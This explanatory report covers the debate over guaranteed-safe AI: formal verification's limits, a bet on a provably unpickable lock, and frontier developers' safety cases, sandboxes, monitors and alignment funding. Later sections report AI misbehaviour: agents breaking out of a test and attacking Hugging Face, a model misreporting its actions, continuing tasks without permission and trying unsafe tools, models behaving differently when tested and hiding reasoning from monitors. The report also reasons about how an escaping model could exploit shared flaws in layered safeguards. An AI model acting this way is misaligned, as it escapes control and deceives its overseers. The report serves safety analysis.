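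Omohundro accepted that proof can't prevent physical failures and said the aim was to limit their probability and the damage they cause. He expected robots following formal rules to eventually do much of the building and maintenance. Until then, a certificate for a ship's design would cover only one source of failure. As Hatfield-Dodds wrote, safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine.

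The situation is similar for self-driving cars. Dickson used them as a test case because companies have spent millions on their safety and still can't guarantee that they won't crash. Omohundro wanted manufacturers to supply checkable certificates for every level, from the chips to the car's effect on society. He thought effective techniques already existed for chips and software, but that the AI and social levels were harder.

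### Verifying the AI or the code it writes

Hatfield-Dodds also rejected attempts to verify a large AI model directly. He argued that even a model with only a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools. Rounding is also a problem, because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the rounded numbers computers use.

Omohundro replied in the comments on *Provably Safe AI* that a proof can use intervals certain to contain the right values. Another commenter objected that in a large language model the intervals would quickly become too wide to be useful. Omohundro explained why with an example in which x lies between 0 and 1. The value of x − x is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods track such connections or split the range into smaller pieces, but doing this for a large network can take an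 enormous amount of computation.

Singh is more optimistic. In the notice for his talk at Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, he complained that people often dismiss formal verification as unable to scale to frontier AI, and he offered more efficient methods that generalise better than benchmarks and red-teaming. If they work as he describes, Hatfield-Dodds's "intractable" is too strong for some properties. But those properties concern what a model writes, and someone would still have to work out what happens when people act on it.

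The 2024 design avoids the problem by leaving the large model unverified. Omohundro would have the model produce a simple program or controller, together with a proof. He argued that a model that can't do this should not act in a dangerous setting. A commenter predicted that such a rule would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every dangerous use of AI.

Tegmark hopes to narrow the performance gap by extracting what a neural network has learned. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described how he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated method then turned the network into Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. The network had learned this algorithm itself, but it is simple enough to be taught to children at school. Nobody knows whether recognising a pedestrian or negotiating a contract can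 be reduced to code short enough to verify. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep its lead on the tasks it does best, which would leave the risks of using it for those tasks unsolved.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, the approach that ARIA turned to in 2026, but he objects to treating it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Some people hope that society could rely on AI tools that produce verified programs and never build AI agents. He thinks this would be unstable, because a few lines of code could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

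Omohundro's main aim is to protect the infrastructure that an AI might attack. Omohundro also argued that provably secure hardware would let people control how much computing power an AI gets and whether it can copy itself. A sceptic replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro admitted that this problem was "potentially huge" and that the period before secure infrastructure is everywhere would be the most dangerous.

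### A bet on a lock

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed projects including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds thought the lock captured the whole disagreement. He offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail, and Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking, or if there are fewer than three matching copies of the lock. The design has to be public and allow at least a thousand different secure keys. If the locks exist by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody credible tries to pick one, each man gives half his stake to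 charity. The team behind LessWrong would settle disputes.

Ignoring the charity outcome, Goldhaber needed at least a 1 in 11 chance of winning (about 9%) for the odds to be fair. He later told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software with physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede because he was unsure how far AI assistance alone might go. No qualifying lock had come to light by early December 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win at the first deadline.

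That would be only modest evidence that such a lock is impossible, since hardly anyone seems to have tried to make one. But even for a lock, which is much simpler than a power grid or a laboratory, the readers couldn't easily agree on what the proof should rule out. One asked whether an electronic probe shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts, would count as a pick. Omohundro replied that every security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers. He suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a picker could learn nothing about the right key. This design is promising, but it still needs a model of what a determined person can physically do to the lock.

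### What cheaper proof changes

In his fourth limitation, Dickson predicted that AI would help too late. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems but saw little sign that it could build the models or gather the data. He argued that human-level AI wouldn't be enough, because human experts had already spent millions of hours on these problems. He expected major help only from superintelligence, if at all.

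Progress in machine proof has been fast since then. Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote in August 2024 that many researchers expected that in about two years AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on Stanford's computer science website, cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proved theorems in Lean at the level of a silver medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also says that Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access rules. In 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream programming (Willison 2025). The verified rewrite of zlib is another sign of progress.

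All this weakens the objection that verification takes too much labour, at least for software. It also counts against the idea that only superintelligence could make formal methods useful against serious AI threats, because verified software is a defence against one such threat, AI-driven hacking. But Dickson had already allowed for progress in proving theorems, so most of his case doesn't depend on proofs taking a lot of labour.

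In the formula above, a better proof lowers ε but doesn't change δ. If the doubt about the model (δ) is 1%, cutting the proven risk (ε) from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total from 1.1% to about 1%. Dougherty described the same limit in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), writing that proofs connect a program to its specification but don't connect the specification to the world. He still thought verification could greatly strengthen critical software such as SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely.

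A commenter under *Provably Safe AI* who had worked in cryptography warned that designs with security proofs often fail, either because the proof is wrong or because the definition of "secure" is. Cryptographers kept making these mistakes after decades of research. Lean can nearly eliminate wrong proofs, but it can't detect a wrong definition, just as it can't detect a weakened specification. In *Asking the Right Question*, humans still have to decide whether the question is the right one.

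AI may also become good at building world models, and Dickson's evidence from 2024 is too old to rule that out. Omohundro expects AI to translate engineering manuals and scientific papers into Lean, which would save much work. But even a faithful translation would omit whatever the source omits. To reduce δ, an AI would have to find those omissions, for example by designing experiments in which the model might fail. AI's record at writing proofs is weak evidence of how well it would do that.

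People may also slow the switch to verified code. Goldhaber and Omohundro described a hopeful scenario in which AI would begin replacing the world's insecure code with verified code in 2025, and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. In 2026, AI models were still finding serious flaws in established software such as OpenBSD. One reader had told them in 2024 that even if AI did all the proving, the slow part would probably be getting programmers to change how they work and replacing physical infrastructure.

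## What frontier developers did

Frontier developers train the AI systems that the 2024 paper is most concerned about, so their choices matter more to GS AI than those of any seminar organiser or public funder. No frontier developer is known to have run a model behind a gatekeeper that blocks any action that lacks a certificate. The closest known step came in September 2026, when OpenAI proposed that developers should write a structured argument for safety before continuing a frontier training run. The 2024 paper also argued that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, but it called for a quantitative guarantee, whereas OpenAI's guidelines rely on tests, monitoring and the judgement of senior staff.

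### Staff, and a resignation

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists a frontier developer as the affiliation of only one of its seventeen authors, Christian Szegedy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The paper credits Szegedy with an agenda that dates from 2020, three years before Musk founded xAI, so it didn't begin as an xAI project. An author's affiliation on a position paper also doesn't commit the employer to anything.

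Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic who worked at Anthropic, spoke only for himself in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said he gave the talk because he had seen many papers "substantially over-claim". His scepticism doesn't establish what Anthropic thinks of the framework.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic raised a question about how ARIA is governed. Clifford, who had chaired the agency since 2022, became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs at the start of September 2026, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to keep both posts. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, a government department had reviewed the overlap and agreed safeguards, including that he would step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, still called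 it a "clear conflict of interest". Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

ARIA has a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers, so its chair had taken a job with one of its suppliers. Anthropic said he had no part in those commercial discussions and couldn't see them. The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of anything improper, though Onwurah still wanted to see the conflict-of-interest assessments. ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning strand of Safeguarded AI the previous autumn and published its new thesis in May, so the timing doesn't suggest a link between the job and the programme's change of direction.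 ARIA's licence to use Anthropic's models is also not evidence that Anthropic uses anything ARIA has funded.

### Paying for other people's research

Several developers help fund one branch of GS AI indirectly, through the Alignment Project, a British government scheme. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models and studies their risks, launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Anthropic and ARIA were among the first backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the new total of £27 million.

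The first round drew more than 800 applications, of which the UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One of the 60 is Scientist AI, Bengio's project at LawZero. The grant supports LawZero's method of rewriting training data, called contextualization, and a pair of components that communicate in ordinary language. One component proposes hypotheses and the other checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own.

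The institute calls this checker a verifier, but it evaluates the quality of hypotheses about the world, whereas the verifier in the 2024 paper proves that the risk from an action stays below a limit. The grant therefore mostly helps LawZero build a better world model.

OpenAI's share of the grant is also a small part of LawZero's funding. The UK AI Security Institute's first-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to its *The Alignment Project*. If LawZero received the maximum, and each backer's money was spread evenly across all projects, OpenAI's share would be about £200,000. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero more than a hundred times the maximum grant.

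Developers didn't necessarily choose LawZero, either. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect which projects the institute picked, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Bengio sits on the scheme's advisory board, but the institute mentions only its own staff, expert reviewers and a moderation board in its account of the selection.

Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, explained the company's contribution by saying that no single organisation would solve the hardest problems and that independent teams should test different assumptions and approaches. Her statement appears in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It reads as a case for funding many approaches at once, so OpenAI most likely has no particular view on Scientist AI.

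In its announcement, the institute describes only two of the other 59 projects. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what they should remember or forget. In the other, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Neither project is building the three-part design, but the second could conceivably help with LawZero's theorem, because knowing that distribution might make the unknown factor C easier to estimate.

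The remaining 57 grants may include work that is closer to GS AI. ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists probabilistic methods and guarantees in reinforcement learning among the call's topics. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the scheme two aims. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, which is the purpose of a gatekeeper. The other is to design systems that don't try.

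Two of the advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, support the project because it seeks provable guarantees of alignment. Lincoln argued in her statement for the UK AI Security Institute that proofs are suited to problems whose solutions must withstand optimisation pressure. An AI trained hard against an imperfect check will tend to find the check's gaps, and a proof leaves no gaps within the cases it covers. But researchers can prove such a result about a training method or a set of rules for questioning an AI without modelling the outside world, so a grant for provable guarantees does not necessarily fund GS AI.

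The scheme may not grow much further. In February the institute was planning a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August it was saying on its website that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

### From thresholds to safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation have long used safety cases. For AI, the 2024 framework paper called for "a positive safety case providing quantifiable guarantees". It accepted either tests or theory as support, although it expected dangerous systems to need a world model as well. Its scale of danger was the developer Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which run from systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk to systems at or above human level. The paper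 expected stronger guarantees to become increasingly critical from level 3, where a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows some autonomy.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A GS AI specification would replace "sufficiently" with a number. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework in May as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

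In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The table compares OpenAI's guidelines with the 2024 design.

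| | GS AI | OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The probability of harm is below a stated limit | An evidence-based argument about the risks of a training run |
| Main support | A world model and a certificate | Tests, reviews of training data, evidence from earlier runs |
| Who or what decides | A verifier | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| What restrains the AI | A gate that refuses uncertified actions | A sandbox, with monitors that can pause the run |
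| What it covers | The system's effects in use | Reinforcement learning only |

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the guidelines' "dissent report", in which another member of staff looks for holes in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The team in charge of training must respond. The case then goes to the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. If staff later find something that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause every affected run. GS AI needs a formal version of this rule, because a certificate no longer holds once an assumption behind it fails.

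Other guidelines deal with what the model learns. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists penalties for models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, and limits on how often a model may recognise that someone is testing it. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide the parts that monitors look for. These measures include thresholds for particular behaviours, but none of the published accounts mentions a limit on the overall probability of harm.

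A monitor and a gate also differ in what happens when nobody is sure an action is safe. OpenAI wants live monitors that miss very little, alert someone on call, and automatically pause a run if nobody responds in time. In the water tank example, a monitor would let the controller open the inlet and sound an alarm if the level rose too far, while a gate would keep the inlet shut until someone had proved that opening it was safe. A monitor lets far more useful work continue, but it has to detect the problem before the harm becomes irreversible.

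OpenAI justified aiming lower than aviation or nuclear power by saying that equally rigorous safety cases would be hard to make for AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is the closest thing to a stated reason for not demanding a GS AI guarantee, but applying it to the framework is an inference, since OpenAI was not discussing the 2024 paper. It is a fair objection to a guarantee about the model itself, but a weaker one to a gate, which checks the model's outputs and doesn't depend on understanding its internals.

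In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about listing risks one by one. A list can only contain the risks somebody has thought of, and world models have the same weakness. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

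### What the safety cases rest on

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases in its own work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. The company now trains its frontier models in sandboxes and virtual machines without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

The 2024 paper contains a calculation that could be used to estimate how often such layers would all fail at once. If two safeguards each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² cases. For example, if a sandbox fails to stop 1 in 100 escape attempts and a monitor independently misses 1 in 100, then 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both.

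But suppose 1 attempt in 200 exploits a flaw that defeats both safeguards, perhaps because the same machine runs them. Each safeguard can still have a failure rate of 1 in 100, but at least 1 attempt in 200 now succeeds, fifty times as many as before. A capable model trying to escape will look for this kind of shared flaw. To give a quantitative guarantee, OpenAI would have to show how often its safeguards fail together, which is much harder than measuring each one separately.

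Red-teaming is of limited help, for the statistical reason given in the 2024 paper. Even 300 failed escape attempts would only rule out a success rate above about 1%, and a stronger model might try different kinds of escape.

The sandbox is probably the part of OpenAI's system where formal proof would help most. "No message from this machine reaches the internet" is much easier to specify than "this model is aligned", and engineers can write down how the network is supposed to work. Royce Moon's containment research and ARIA's cybersecurity projects aim for this kind of guarantee. OpenAI's post describes testing the containment but doesn't mention proving any of it.

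OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are much like the affirmative case Ben Goldhaber had asked for. If all four held up, they would be good evidence about the models Apollo examined, but they wouldn't supply the failure rate he also wanted.

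OpenAI's experience gives some support to the argument about testing that Dalrymple and his colleagues made in 2024. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring, then restored some access. It concluded that this showed the value of iterative deployment, releasing a system gradually and learning from what goes wrong. Dalrymple and his colleagues would draw the opposite lesson, because a developer can learn from a failure only if the failure is survivable.

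David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, shares part of the worry held by proponents of guaranteed-safe AI. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reported his warning that models may recognise a test, behave well for it, and act differently in real use. He thought OpenAI was careless and wanted better engineering practice, with layers of redundancy and the kind of slow, careful planning found in nuclear power plants and busy airports. He did not, in that account, ask for proof of safety.

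On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Such a limit would restrict how capable a model may become, unlike a GS AI specification, which restricts what it may cause. OpenAI also argued that common standards would let a developer be cautious without falling behind rivals. Dalrymple had the same problem in mind when he modelled the race between developers as a stag hunt.

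An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all three relied on testing what models can do, adding safeguards, and stopping if the safeguards fell short. Developers have revised their policies since then, and this report has not established whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI now requires a formal guarantee anywhere.

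### Models that prove theorems

Frontier developers have probably helped guaranteed-safe AI most by building models that are good at proofs, though they had many other reasons to build them. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, and ARIA redesigned its programme partly because it expected general-purpose models to provide this ability. But being able to prove theorems doesn't make a model itself safer.

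Suppose a model m receives a request q and writes a program p. Three statements about safety are then easy to confuse.

(1) For every input x, p(x) obeys a rule.

(2) For every request q, m's answer obeys the rule.

(3) Given a world model M, P(harm from using m) ≤ ε.

When an AI writes verified code, it proves that one program follows a rule. Even after it has done this a million times, its next answer could still break the rule. Ruling that out would require verifying the network itself, which is usually too large to verify.

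A gate avoids this problem by accepting only answers that come with a valid proof. It needs no world model if the rule concerns only what *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls input-output relations.

The third statement is about how inputs relate to outcomes, and it does need one. Suppose an AI writes the software for a hospital pump and proves that the program never orders more than 5 millilitres of a drug per hour. If a nurse loads the drug at twice the usual strength, the patient gets a double dose and the proof is still valid. Ruling this out would require a world model that includes how staff prepare the drug and a specification that limits the dose reaching the patient.

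The proof also covers only the program, so an agent could produce a flawless proof and still behave dishonestly or unsafely while writing the program. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra partly because, in tests, it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. The model also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

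A gate could probably prevent some of that misbehaviour. A developer could require a valid permission from the user for every call to an outside tool, and prove that the software around the model never lets a call through without one. Honesty is harder to enforce this way. A program can compare "I ran the tests" with a log of the agent's actions, but it can't easily check whether a summary leaves out a fact the user needed.

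### Training on ARIA's tools

Dalrymple hoped that developers would use ARIA's tools to train their models. In the November 2025 interview with ARIA, he said that frontier AI companies were eager for new and difficult training tasks, and that verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol could supply such tasks. ARIA would release the toolkit as open source, so any company could use it.

He argued that a proof checker gives feedback that is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. If a model is asked to write a sorting program and scored on three test lists, it can store the three answers. A proof checker would reject that program, because the model has to prove that, for every possible list, the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. As with the zlib theorem, the specification has to be complete. Without the requirement that the items be the same, a program that always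 returns an empty list would pass.

OpenAI clearly has a use for training tasks like these. Its safety-case guidelines treat rewards for cheating as a cause of misaligned behaviour and recommend using both AI agents and people to find flawed tasks. Tasks with a trustworthy checker would probably appeal to OpenAI and its competitors. But they would cover only work that somebody can specify exactly, which excludes most of what people ask AI agents to do.

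Dalrymple named no company that had agreed to train on the toolkit. The core software wasn't due until 2027, so there was little to train on at that point. The lack of a known user by the end of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether developers will want it.

Dalrymple expected both sides to gain, because models trained on the tools would be better at using them, which would make the tools more valuable. Teams that verify software would benefit even if the developers changed nothing else. But a developer could train on every task ARIA publishes and still release the model without a safety gate.
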